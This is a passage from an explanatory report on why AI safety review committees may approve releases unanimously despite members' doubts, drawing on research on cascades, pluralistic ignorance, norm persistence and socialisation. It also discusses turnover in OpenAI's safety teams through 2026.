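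| Ana and Ben split, Carla and Dev split, and Ewa's evidence misleads her | 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.30 | 1.3% |
| Any of these | | 24.9% |

If all five instead voted at once on their own evidence, they would all approve only if everyone's evidence was misleading. The chance of that is 0.30⁵, or 0.24%. The chance of a mistaken majority would be 16.3%, made up of 13.2% for exactly three approvals, 2.8% for four and 0.24% for five.

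Speaking in turn therefore makes a wrong majority about one and a half times as likely, and a wrong unanimous approval about 80 times as likely. A safe model would get all five approvals 59.5% of the time if the members spoke in turn and 16.8% of the time if they voted simultaneously. An outsider who knew only that the committee was unanimous should put the chance that the model is safe at about 75% if the members spoke in turn and nearly 99% if they voted simultaneously. When all five approve an unsafe model after speaking in turn, on average between two and three of them have evidence against it.

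If members facing a tie followed their own evidence instead of flipping a coin, the chance of a wrong unanimous approval would fall from 19.5% to 9%, and the chance of a wrong majority from 24.9% to 18.1%. A wrong unanimous approval would still be about 37 times as likely as in a simultaneous vote.

Rank and expertise could make matters worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the person with the most accurate information speaks first, everyone else follows. If the biologist who is right 80% of the time speaks before colleagues who are right 65% of the time, the committee is unanimously wrong in one decision out of five. The committee might do better if she spoke last, though Bikhchandani and colleagues doubt that groups would adopt such an order on their own.

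Most importantly, the model leaves out conversation. Its members see each other's positions but not the reasons for them, whereas a real committee can ask Carla what she found. If all five reported their evidence honestly and the committee followed the balance of that evidence, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to 16.3%, the same as with a simultaneous vote. The arithmetic therefore applies best to a hurried meeting in which members state their positions in turn without explaining them.

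The example also assumes that each member has separate evidence. Members who all relied on one misleading report would be wrong in any speaking order. And it treats a wrong approval as no worse than a wrong refusal. If the members instead required more than a 70% chance of safety before approving, Ana would refuse even with favourable evidence, Ben would learn nothing from her refusal, and the committee would turn down every model in a cascade towards caution.

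The cascade is fragile because Carla, Dev and Ewa add approvals without adding evidence, so the whole committee is relying on Ana and Ben. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a new public fact can break a cascade even if it is slightly less informative than one member's private evidence. If the chair reads out a mildly worrying test result just before Carla speaks, and her own evidence is also unfavourable, she now has reason to object. Conformity from fear of punishment, by contrast, tends to grow firmer as more people conform.

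### Doubts that almost everyone has

In the mid-1990s, the board of a small public health group in Denver spent months discussing a plan to give drug users clean needles illegally, which almost none of its members wanted to do. The group hoped to prevent the spread of HIV, but the city council had refused to legalise the practice, and one outspoken board member proposed going ahead anyway. Mary Seawell, the vice-president, and seven others were uncomfortable with the idea but didn't say so. "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did," she told the Stanford Social Innovation Review. When she finally objected, several colleagues quickly agreed with her.

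This is pluralistic ignorance. The idea goes back to the psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s, according to *Pluralistic ignorance*, a history of its uses in research on organisations. It can look like a cascade, since in both cases people take their cue from others, but in a cascade they also change their minds. Carla now thinks the model is probably safe, if only just, whereas Seawell never came to think the plan was a good one.

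Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, looked for the same pattern among company directors. They surveyed outside directors, whose role is to assess a company's strategy independently, at more than 200 midsized public corporations. When a company performed badly, its outside directors were likely to keep their doubts to themselves if no one else on the board voiced any. Without their dissent, the other directors also held back, and the company persisted with its strategy.

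A survey of directors at more than 200 companies is much better evidence than one anecdote from Denver. The directors also resemble the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, who sit on the company's board, more closely than most experimental subjects do. But the survey relies on what directors chose to report, and it can't show that the strategy would have changed if they had spoken up. These directors also already had a visible reason for concern in their companies' poor results, while a safety committee may see no comparable warning before a release causes harm.

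A reluctance to look foolish could help sustain the misunderstanding. Malenko, in a theoretical study of boards, cites a 1989 survey by Lorsch and MacIver in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position. One of their main reasons was not wanting to appear incompetent or uninformed in front of their peers. Malenko also quotes a director who had approved a controversial loan because it was "hard to sit in a room and disagree with people you respect". A director who hides her doubts out of embarrassment may still take everyone else's silence as agreement.

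People who never meet as a committee may misread each other in similar ways. *Pluralistic ignorance and the persistence of positive analyst reactions to repurchase plans* argues that stock analysts underestimate how many of their peers also have reservations about companies that buy back their own shares.

The misreading affects whether a member thinks it is worth speaking. Suppose that four of the five people on a safety committee have doubts, and that each would object if she expected at least one colleague to support her. Together they could carry the decision, but each thinks she would be alone, so none speaks up. Westphal suggests, among other things, teaching people about pluralistic ignorance and having members write down the pros and cons anonymously for a leader to read aloud. The notes would reveal the doubts without anyone having to go first.

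The first person to object can suffer for it even when most of the others agree. The quarrel between the Denver group's outspoken member and the rest of the board started the organisation's collapse. Seawell had misjudged how many people agreed with her, but she may have been right to expect trouble.

### Facts that only one member knows

A committee can approve a release unanimously without anyone hiding a doubt. For example, all five members might have read a report on a new model that contains four reassuring results. Each member also knows a different worrying fact from her own work, such as a remark by a tester or a fault in a safeguard. Each therefore counts four facts for release and one against, although together they know of five against.

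Discussion may not correct this, because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. The chance that at least one of five people mentions a reassuring fact they all know is 1 − 0.70⁵, or 83%, while a worrying fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance of being mentioned. On average the committee would hear 3.3 of the reassuring facts and 1.5 of the worrying ones, and would probably leave the meeting more confident than the evidence warranted.

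Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this kind of problem with university students. Groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had the most good qualities. In some groups, everyone read the complete profiles. In others, the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only a quarter of A's good points and all of his bad ones. In one version of the experiment, they did the reverse for Candidate B:

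| Type of fact | A, full profile | A, as each member saw him | B, full profile | B, as each member saw him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Negative | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Each group still had all the facts between its members, and the researchers had warned everyone that their colleagues might know things they didn't. Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information.

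The candidate with the most support before the discussion usually won. Afterwards, members of groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most had already read those points. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, which their colleagues could have told them. Stasser and Titus suggest that people more easily recall facts that fit their preference, and also feel expected to argue for the option they favour.

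The researchers had hoped that disagreement would help. In a second version of the divided-information test, they split the initial support between B and C so that no wrong answer would start with a clear lead. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% when B had been the favourite, a difference small enough to be due to chance. All seven groups that chose A had begun with at least two members who preferred him. A safety committee could likewise argue at length about which of two safeguards to use and overlook a reason to use neither.

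In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid group members to choose well, because students choosing an imaginary politician may not have tried very hard. They also gave every quality a fixed rating so that members agreed on what counted as good. The groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Two meta-analyses suggest that the pattern is general. Lu and colleagues pooled 65 studies and found, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts supporting it were scattered among members than when everyone had them. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009), combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found a correlation of 0.69 for the preference for common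 knowledge. It would have been close to zero if groups had given equal time to facts that everyone knew and facts that only one person knew. Whether a model is safe enough is usually a question of judgement, where nobody can demonstrate the right answer. On such questions the correlation was 0.86, though that figure comes from only four studies.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that groups shared more when their members were alike or could have reached the right answer alone, so the groups with the most to gain from sharing tended to share less. A developer that draws its safety committee from different functions, as OpenAI says it does, gets a wider range of knowledge but may find it harder to get members to share it.

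*Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, by Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, found a similar pattern among senior business executives, who chose among job candidates after looking up information for themselves. The executives mentioned facts that everyone had found more often than facts that one person had found, although the underlying process seemed to differ from the one in the laboratory.

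People may have a social reason to repeat what everybody knows. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* proposes that group members think better of one another's abilities when they exchange facts they all know. Leaders, experts and other high-status members need this approval less, and they raise more facts that only they know. If this holds on a safety committee, the newest member would be the least likely to mention evidence that only she has.

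More discussion would not necessarily help. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that only one member knew, and discussing the facts they all knew made no difference. A committee could discuss every page of a Capabilities Report and still miss the tester's remark that was left out of it.

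It may help if members know what their colleagues know. *How do small groups make decisions?*, which applies theories of group decisions to the standing committees that assess trainee doctors, argues that this awareness affects how well a group shares information. A chair who knows that Dev spent last week with the cybersecurity testers can ask him about it.

### Groupthink and its difficulties

Groupthink, the best-known explanation of bad unanimous decisions, is broader than any of these mechanisms. The psychologist Irving Janis proposed it in 1972 after studying failures of American foreign policy, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He concluded that members of a close-knit group can come to value agreement so highly that they stop examining the alternatives realistically. He considered this more likely when the group was isolated from outside opinion, had a leader who pushed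 a preferred option, and was under stress. The symptoms he described include self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, and an illusion that everybody agrees.

This description of groupthink is easy to recognise, but that is weak evidence for it. Janis already knew which decisions had turned out badly when he looked for what had gone wrong in the meetings. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* warns of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision too much by its result. If a cohesive group with a forceful leader happens to choose well, historians looking for groupthink may never study it.

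Experiments and surveys offer little support for the idea that closeness silences people. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when all members had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had clues of her own, because they pooled what they knew. In Westphal and Bednar's study of corporate boards, pluralistic ignorance was most likely where directors had few friendships with each other and differed in background. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a modest positive correlation (0.20) between information sharing and cohesion, although sharing may just as easily produce closeness as result from it.

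These results do not rule out harmful loyalty. Benoît Monin, a psychologist who studies pluralistic ignorance, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people usually attribute silence on boards to cohesion, and he found the opposite result thought-provoking. He and the two researchers agree that social ties can make people either more or less likely to voice doubts, and that nobody has yet established when each happens. The research also did not test Janis's claims about isolation or domineering leaders. A safety committee whose members share a mission, work in strict secrecy and face a launch date could well meet his conditions.

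Groupthink is a poor diagnosis because it combines several causes and symptoms that can occur separately. Pluralistic ignorance, the illusion that everyone agrees, can arise among people who barely know each other. In a cascade, people follow earlier speakers because they believe those speakers knew something, whether or not they like them. The students whom Stasser and Titus assigned to groups at random had no history of loyalty to one another, yet most of those whose information was divided among them chose the wrong candidate. A chair who is told that her committee suffers from groupthink might try to make its members less friendly, which could make them less willing to admit their doubts.

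### What to look for in a safety committee

To tell these processes apart, an investigator would need to know what members thought before and after the meeting, who spoke first, and which relevant facts each had. The table shows what one would expect to find behind a unanimous approval in each case, and includes genuine agreement for comparison.

| Explanation | Private ratings before the meeting | Private ratings afterwards | Effect of speaking order | Missing from the record |
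|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | Favourable | Favourable | Little | Nothing important |
| Information cascade | Mixed or unfavourable | Favourable, though perhaps only just | Large: the verdict follows the first speakers | Evidence held by later speakers |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Mostly doubtful | Still doubtful | Large if an early speaker admits a doubt | The doubts themselves |
| Unshared facts | Favourable | Favourable, often more firmly | Smaller | Facts known to one member |

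The effect of speaking order can be detected only over many meetings. If a committee approved a model after Ana spoke first, nobody can rerun the meeting with Ewa speaking first. But a chair could randomize the order for each review and see whether the committee's verdicts match the first speaker's initial private rating more closely than anyone else's. This test would be stronger if members wrote down their ratings before they arrived, since by the end of a cascade they may misremember what they first thought.

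Unshared facts are the hardest to detect, because ratings would show that members were satisfied both before and after the meeting. To find these facts, someone would have to ask each member separately what she knew about the model and compare the answers with the minutes. The reports and reasoning that OpenAI keeps on file might include a fact that nobody discussed, but they would not include one that a member learned elsewhere and never mentioned.

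The processes can also occur together. Ben may follow Ana because he trusts her evidence, while Carla remains unconvinced but infers from the two approvals that she is alone in her doubts. Dev, hearing three people agree, may decide that the odd result he saw last week isn't worth bringing up. Because Ben, Carla and Dev have different reasons, an investigator who attributed their agreement to a single cause would misdescribe at least two of them.

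Private ratings also help to distinguish pluralistic ignorance from fear and a sense of futility, which can silence a member whatever she thinks her colleagues believe. After the meeting, each member could give her own rating and guess what her colleagues' ratings were. If four out of five rated the model unsafe and each guessed that the others thought it safe, showing them the results might be enough to reopen the decision. If they had guessed correctly and kept quiet anyway, they would learn nothing new from the results, and the chair would have to find out what they were afraid of or why they thought objecting was useless.

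## How a norm of silence outlasts the members who began it

Replacing the members of an overly quiet safety committee one at a time would not fix the problem if each newcomer picked up the habit before the last of the old members left. The committee would still have a norm of silence, a shared and usually unwritten expectation that members do not raise certain doubts, and no current member might know how it started. For example, members might still avoid questioning the biology tests because a former chair, who retired years ago, used to snap at anyone who did.

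No published study appears to have followed a norm of silence through the turnover of a real committee. But psychologists have planted false beliefs in small laboratory groups, replaced the members one by one, and watched how long the beliefs lasted. They call each replacement a generation, so a group of four changes completely after four generations.

### A false norm in a dark room

Most of these experiments use an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move a few inches. Because the movement isn't real, people can't measure it, so they rely on one another's estimates. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had confederates posing as participants give greatly exaggerated estimates, and most of the real participants then gave similar ones.

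Jacobs and Campbell (1961) added turnover. Their confederates claimed that the light moved 15 or 16 inches, while people judging alone said about 4. The version with the most confederates began with three of them and one real participant. After each round of estimates, a new real participant replaced one confederate. By the fourth generation, everyone in the group was a real participant, and they passed the exaggeration on to newcomers without knowing that anyone had planted it.

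The false tradition faded even in Jacobs and Campbell's strongest version of the experiment, which they had thought might make it permanent. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, report that significant traces remained for about four or five generations after the last confederate had gone, and that estimates then tended to return to those of groups with no confederates. Jacobs and Campbell attributed the decline to small corrections that added up, as each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people he learned from. Starting with more confederates made no clear difference.

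Even so, after four generations, a group of four no longer includes anyone who sat with a confederate. The false norm lasted at least that long, among people who had no stake in it and had never met before.

### Why some false norms last longer

In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif thought Jacobs and Campbell had tested a norm with a poor chance of lasting. It was almost four times the natural estimate, and it allowed only an inch of variation when people's own guesses usually spread over about seven inches. In a fairer test, published in 1976, MacNeil and Sherif put four high school boys who didn't know each other in a dark room and told them that military and space programmes needed to know how accurately people could judge the movement of a light. Each boy called out 30 estimates per generation.

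In two groups, confederates gave figures between 9 and 15 inches, centred on 12. In two others, they gave figures between 15 and 21 inches, centred on 18. Another two groups had no confederates. The researchers ran eight more generations after the last confederate had left.

| Generation without confederates | Average with no planted norm | Average after the 12-inch norm | Estimates still within 9–15 inches | Average after the 18-inch norm | Estimates still within 15–21 inches |
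|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
| 7 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 37% | 7.1 | 1% |
| 8 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

If the longest-serving boy left each time, nobody in the fourth generation had ever met a confederate, and nobody in the seventh had met anyone who had. The groups that inherited the 12-inch norm still averaged 8.1 inches, about 3 inches more than groups that had inherited no norm. By the eighth generation the three kinds of group no longer differed significantly, but with only two groups of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

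MacNeil and Sherif concluded that more arbitrary norms don't last as long. They consider a norm more arbitrary the further it is from what the current members would settle on by themselves in current conditions. The 18-inch norm was more arbitrary, and it collapsed much sooner.

Their averages suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In the third generation, the groups that had started at 12 inches and those that had started at 18 were almost level, at 10.5 and 10.6 inches, so they were about equally far from the natural estimate. One generation later, the 12-inch groups averaged 9.9 inches and the 18-inch groups 8.2. The difference could be chance, or perhaps the 18-inch groups were more divided, with older members still guessing high and newer ones guessing low, so that the average fell whenever an older member left.

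Weick and Gilfillan (1971) used a game in place of the light. As MacNeil and Sherif describe it, three men each had to pick a number from 0 to 10, without communicating, so that the three numbers added up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters taught some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then ran the game through 11 generations of players. Groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures were just as easy. Groups with a complicated one had switched to something simpler by the fourth generation.

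The experimenters told every newcomer which procedure his group used, so this is weaker evidence that members can keep a norm going on their own. It does suggest that people keep an arbitrary norm when it is easy to follow. In a committee meeting, saying nothing is usually the easier choice. The harm from a missed danger comes later and mostly to other people, and a group that never feels that harm has little reason to look for a better habit.

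MacNeil and Sherif contrast two norms from outside the laboratory, one that disappeared and one that has lasted. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Old soldiers at first had some success teaching this to conscripts, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still did it. English spelling has kept rules that Norman-French scribes introduced centuries ago and that still cause trouble.

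Silence on a committee is probably more like conventional spelling than like the army's custom. Someone who spells phonetically looks ignorant even if everybody would benefit from a change, and the first member to object can likewise look difficult to colleagues who share her doubts. The army also took in many newcomers at once, while a committee that replaces one member at a time puts each new member alone among people who already know the custom.

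### When the group is an organisation

The boys in Jacobs and Campbell's dark-room experiment were strangers, whereas members of a safety committee share an employer and hold positions that existed before they arrived. Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, tested whether such institutional ties affect how well a norm persists. She repeated the experiment but told some participants that they belonged to an organisation, and in one version a participant also held an office in it. The more institutional the setting, the more uniformly successive generations held the false norm, the better they maintained it, and the more they resisted attempts to change it.

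Zucker's explanation concerns what people think they are copying. A later review (Zucker, 1987) describes an institutional practice as one that is rule-like and part of a formal structure, and not tied to particular people. A newcomer who thinks that the light moves 12 inches because Tom says so can stop believing it when Tom leaves, but his departure makes no difference if she thinks 12 inches is how this organisation measures. In Mesoudi and Whiten's interpretation, people conform more readily when they are conscious of belonging to a group. Members of a safety committee would have both reasons to conform.

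Zucker's experiment is the most relevant of the four here because committees are formal by design. The same process that can preserve silence should also help a habit of questioning survive, if newcomers learn that whoever holds a certain seat always asks what the tests left out.

A norm may also grow out of something that nobody meant as a rule. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, researchers gave the first participants in each chain a story that described a danger but forbade nothing. For example, purple berries on an island are poisonous to yellow creatures called Glerks. Across four generations of participants, they found evidence that new norms could emerge simply from one generation learning from another. Similarly, a committee member might say, "the chair was in a hurry last time, so I left out the sabotage tests". After a few retellings, the committee may come to treat the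 sabotage tests as something it doesn't discuss.

### A simple model of persistence

A short calculation illustrates how much the survival of a norm of silence depends on the attention newcomers pay to their predecessors. It assumes a committee much simpler than any real one.

Suppose a company repeatedly replaces a whole committee at once, and each newcomer gives weight w to the norm she inherits and 1 − w to her own reading of the situation. Each replacement shrinks the gap between the norm and that reading to w times its former size, so after g replacements the gap is w^g times its original size. Halving it takes ln 0.5 / ln w replacements, which is about 3 when w is 0.8 and about 13.5 when w is 0.95.

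Suppose the original members voice only two of every ten doubts they have, while newcomers left to themselves would voice all ten. With w at 0.8, the first set of newcomers voices 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 of every ten.

| Complete replacements | Doubts voiced out of ten, w = 0.59 | w = 0.8 | w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
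| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.2 |

The figure of 0.59 comes from MacNeil and Sherif's data. Their groups without a planted norm averaged 4.75 inches over the eight generations. The groups with the 12-inch norm began 6.45 inches above that average and ended 2.55 inches above it, after seven boys had been replaced. The gap therefore shrank to about 0.88 of its size with each replacement, or to 0.59 over the four replacements it takes to change a whole group. For the 18-inch norm, the figure is 0.35. Each newcomer gave the group somewhat more weight than these figures, because members were replaced one at a time and the norm passed from person to person more than once before all four had gone.

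If silence declined at these estimated rates, two complete changes of membership would remove about two-thirds of it. There are reasons to think it lasts longer.

Everyone in the dark room had to give an estimate, so a boy who thought the light had moved 9 inches said so, and the next newcomer heard him. A committee member with a doubt can keep it to herself. The next newcomer then sees the same lack of objections that she saw and can't tell that anyone's opinion has shifted. Even if the doubting member privately gives the inherited norm no weight, the committee sees her behave as if she gave it full weight (w = 1).

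Estimates can also change in small steps. A boy in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment could say 11 when the others said 12, and nobody would mind. Such small corrections wore down the norm. A committee member has less room for them because, although she can phrase a doubt as a question or mention it only to the chair, at some point she has either questioned the release or let it pass.

Feedback is another difference. Mesoudi and Whiten review experiments in which groups improved as members were replaced, with later generations building paper aeroplanes that flew further and taller spaghetti towers. These experiments had no comparison with one person practising for the same length of time, so they don't prove that groups outdo individuals. But the builders could judge their work by distance or height, and a safety committee has no standard as clear. If it approves a model and no disaster follows,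 the doubts that members withheld may still have been sound.

Newcomers may fail to notice a norm of silence, though, because they can't easily tell a forbidden topic from one that hasn't come up. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an economics experiment in which Schotter and Sopher had successive pairs of people play a game where both gained if they chose the same option. Pairs who received advice from their predecessors settled into stable conventions, while pairs who saw only their predecessors' choices kept fluctuating. A norm of silence might therefore last longer if colleagues explain it to newcomers.

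*Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, a review of methods, points out that newcomers in a typical replacement experiment can also influence the people already there. A new committee member who doesn't know that a subject is off limits could raise it and find that several colleagues had been waiting for someone to do so.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that newcomers would speak freely on their own. If they bring from earlier jobs the untested beliefs that Detert and Edmondson described, a committee could replace every member, lose the old norm entirely, and still be quiet. Silence would then be what MacNeil and Sherif call a natural norm, one that people settle on without being taught. A committee whose current chair punishes objections could also stay quiet without the old norm, because new members can learn from their own experience to fear objecting.

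A committee may stay silent after its members change because it inherited the norm from a departed chair or because present conditions produce the silence. An outsider who saw only the silence couldn't tell which, although the two causes need different remedies. Newcomers could in principle wear down an inherited norm, since nothing in present conditions sustains it. If present conditions produce the silence, new members won't help until those conditions change.

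### Who leaves and who joins

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who left and who joined. Companies have less control over who leaves, and people who disagree with a company have more reason to go. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that organisations attract, select and keep people who suit them, so their members grow more alike over time. In *Keeping the Faith* (1991), Harrison and Carroll used a computer simulation to study how an organisation's culture passes from one set of members to the next, combining the effects of hiring, socialisation (how newcomers learn what a group expects) and departure.

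Selection alone can keep a committee quiet, even if no member changes her behaviour. Suppose half the people a company could appoint are outspoken. Each year, 40% of the outspoken members and 10% of the quiet ones leave. The company fills the vacancies from the same pool without asking who is outspoken. A committee that starts evenly divided will be about one-third outspoken after three years and eventually settle at one-fifth.

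The share of outspoken members stays at one-fifth because arrivals and departures balance. Of every 100 members, 20 are outspoken and 80 are quiet, and 8 from each group leave each year. Half of the 16 people who replace them are outspoken. If recruiters also prefer agreeable candidates, so that only 30% of newcomers are outspoken, the share settles at about one-tenth. If half of newcomers are still outspoken but outspoken members leave at half the original rate, the share rises to one-third.

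Turnover gradually erodes an inherited norm when members leave in an order unrelated to their opinions, as in the laboratory, but it can increase silence when it is mainly the objectors who leave. A company couldn't tell which was happening just by counting the members it had replaced.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched governance at OpenAI until April 2024, gave an account of selection of this kind there to Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*. He said that about 30 people had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought people had been "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, and that the majority's opinion shaped which views seemed reasonable to those who stayed.

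The evidence for selection is weaker than the loss of nearly half the group within months suggests. The count is one critic's estimate, and Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. Selection requires dissenters to leave faster than other employees, but he gave no figure for how many other employees had left. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about AI's risks was crucial. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects.

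### Turnover in OpenAI's safety teams

Changes to OpenAI's safety teams continued after 2024. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, covered the earlier changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* covers those up to July 2026, and the outlet's article on the Preparedness team covers the most recent.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave, and OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team they led |
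| July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaces Aleksander Mądry as head of Preparedness |
| 2024 | Johannes Heidecke succeeds Lilian Weng as head of safety systems |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigns, and OpenAI disbands his AGI Readiness team |
| Spring 2025 | Candela leaves Preparedness to work on healthcare, and several teams share its work |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands the Mission Alignment team after 16 months; Dylan Scandinaro joins from Anthropic to run Preparedness |
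| July 2026 | Heidecke's departure becomes public, with Saachi Jain as interim successor; the safety teams now report to a research executive, Mia Glaese |
| End of July 2026 | Senior staff in existing teams take over Preparedness's subjects, and Scandinaro moves to the implications of self-improving AI |

OpenAI's Preparedness team had three heads in less than three years, and one of them, Scandinaro, held the post for about five months. OpenAI spread the team's work across several teams in 2025, before it recruited Scandinaro. It denies that it disbanded Preparedness in July 2026.

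The staff on the original Safety and Security Committee turned over nearly as fast. The committee began with directors, including Altman, and five other staff members: Mądry, Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki. Less than a year later, Obsolete found that only Knight and Pachocki were still in the same or similar roles at the company.

OpenAI has given reasons for several of these changes. When Candela left Preparedness, a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", which would rotate its leadership yearly to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. In July 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should be integrated into developing the most advanced models and should inform launch decisions earlier and more directly. According to The Next Web, OpenAI described that summer's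 changes to Preparedness as streamlining, ahead of an expected stock market listing.

Chen's plan involves much the same trade-off as placing analysts beside the engineers. Safety researchers who see a model early can ask for changes while they are still easy to make, but critics say that a team inside the research organisation has less power to block a product. The researchers might have more influence over small decisions but less over whether a product is released.

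The departures also had different causes. Leike said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Brundage cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons. Candela said he wanted to go back to building things after years as a manager. Only some of the departures and reorganisations removed people known to disagree with the company.

Outsiders lack the facts needed to apply these experiments to OpenAI. If people left for reasons unrelated to their candour, this much turnover should have weakened any inherited silence. It would have strengthened that silence if the most outspoken left first. Zucker's results suggest that a norm could survive either way if people attach it to the organisation and its offices, and some of those offices have been fairly stable. Altman has led OpenAI throughout, apart from the few days in November 2023, and the Safety Advisory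 Group outlasted several of the teams in the table.

No available data can test these predictions. Nobody has published a measure of how willing OpenAI's reviewers were to object before and after any of these changes. The company doesn't name the members of the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders can't count how many have been replaced (g in the model). The table mostly covers the teams that supplied evidence to the committees, and a team can turn over completely while the committee that reads its reports stays the same.

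Turnover could equally have worn away good habits. A team used to arguing about test results would need to teach newcomers to do the same, and each reorganisation separates people who had learned to argue with one another. One former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures had been so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether the company had done it. Even a brave newcomer in that position would struggle to object that OpenAI was breaking a commitment.

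It is hard to say whether OpenAI is unusual, because team-by-team records are much scarcer for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, and press attention can make OpenAI's departures look more exceptional than they are. Staff also move between the companies. Former OpenAI safety staff founded Anthropic, Schulman moved there in August 2024, and Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. A reviewer who gives up on one company's committee may therefore end up advising a competitor's, and bring what she learned about when to keep quiet.

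## How newcomers learn when to object

Nobody is likely to tell a new member of a safety committee which doubts to keep to herself. She works it out from how a colleague describes the job over lunch, which remarks the chair follows up or lets drop, and eventually how people react when she raises a concern of her own.

Newcomers may feel freest to speak when they first join. In *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, Edmondson, Kerrissey and Bransby studied how psychological safety changes with time in a job. Their data came from about 10,000 American healthcare workers between 2017 and 2021, according to the HR professional body CIPD. In a passage that Roberto (2024) quotes, they report that newcomers arrived feeling safer than longer-serving colleagues, soon lost that feeling, and took years to regain it.

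Reissner, Guenter and de Jong (2024) surveyed 198 newcomers up to four times during their first seven to eight months in a job, covering both what they did and what they held back. Psych Safety's *Exploring Newcomer Voice and Silence Dynamics*, a summary of the study, reports that newcomers pointed out more problems as time passed but withheld just as much as before, so a committee chair might notice only that they were talking more. Those who had settled in best made more suggestions throughout but were slower to start pointing out problems.

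Neither study involved a safety committee. Only 89 of the 198 newcomers answered the last survey, and those who had an unhappy start may have been the most likely to drop out.

### What an induction teaches

Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, set out a theory of how organisations bring people into new roles. The version they published in 1979 describes six pairs of tactics, which a safety committee might use like this:

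| Tactics | What they mean | On a safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Newcomers learn together or one at a time | Three new members attend one briefing, or each meets the chair alone |
| Formal or informal | They train away from the job or while doing it | A member studies old reviews first, or starts with a live one |
| Sequential or random | They follow set steps or no particular order | She observes, then comments, then signs off, or she does whatever comes up |
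| Fixed or variable | They know the timetable or they don't | She becomes a full reviewer after three months, or when the chair thinks she is ready |
| Serial or disjunctive | An experienced member guides them or nobody does | The last biology reviewer hands over to her, or her seat is new |
| Investiture or divestiture | The group affirms who they already are or tries to remake them | Colleagues ask her to keep the habits she learned in virology, or to drop them |

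Researchers usually call the first option in each pair institutionalised and the second individualised. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates with a more institutionalised induction were less likely to have changed, or tried to change, how their job was done. They also reported less stress, more commitment and less intention to quit.

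This result is mixed for a safety committee, because a structured induction might make a reviewer less inclined to question how the committee works but more likely to stay. If outspoken members are usually the first to leave, keeping them could matter more than a small loss of boldness. The study can't settle this because it measured changes to a job rather than objections to a decision, and it relied on graduates' own accounts of their induction and behaviour.

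Combining the six tactics also hides differences that could affect whether newcomers object. A variable timetable counts as individualised, but a member who becomes a full reviewer only when the chair thinks she is ready has a reason not to contradict the chair. Learning from an experienced guide, which counts as institutionalised, could make a newcomer bolder if the guide is outspoken.

Meta-analyses of socialisation have mostly measured whether newcomers feel accepted, understand their role and can do the work. Structured socialisation tactics correlate with all three, and the correlations are strongest for the social tactics, which are providing an experienced guide and an affirming welcome. But a reviewer can feel accepted and do her job well while believing that the job doesn't include asking awkward questions.

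### Earning the right to disagree

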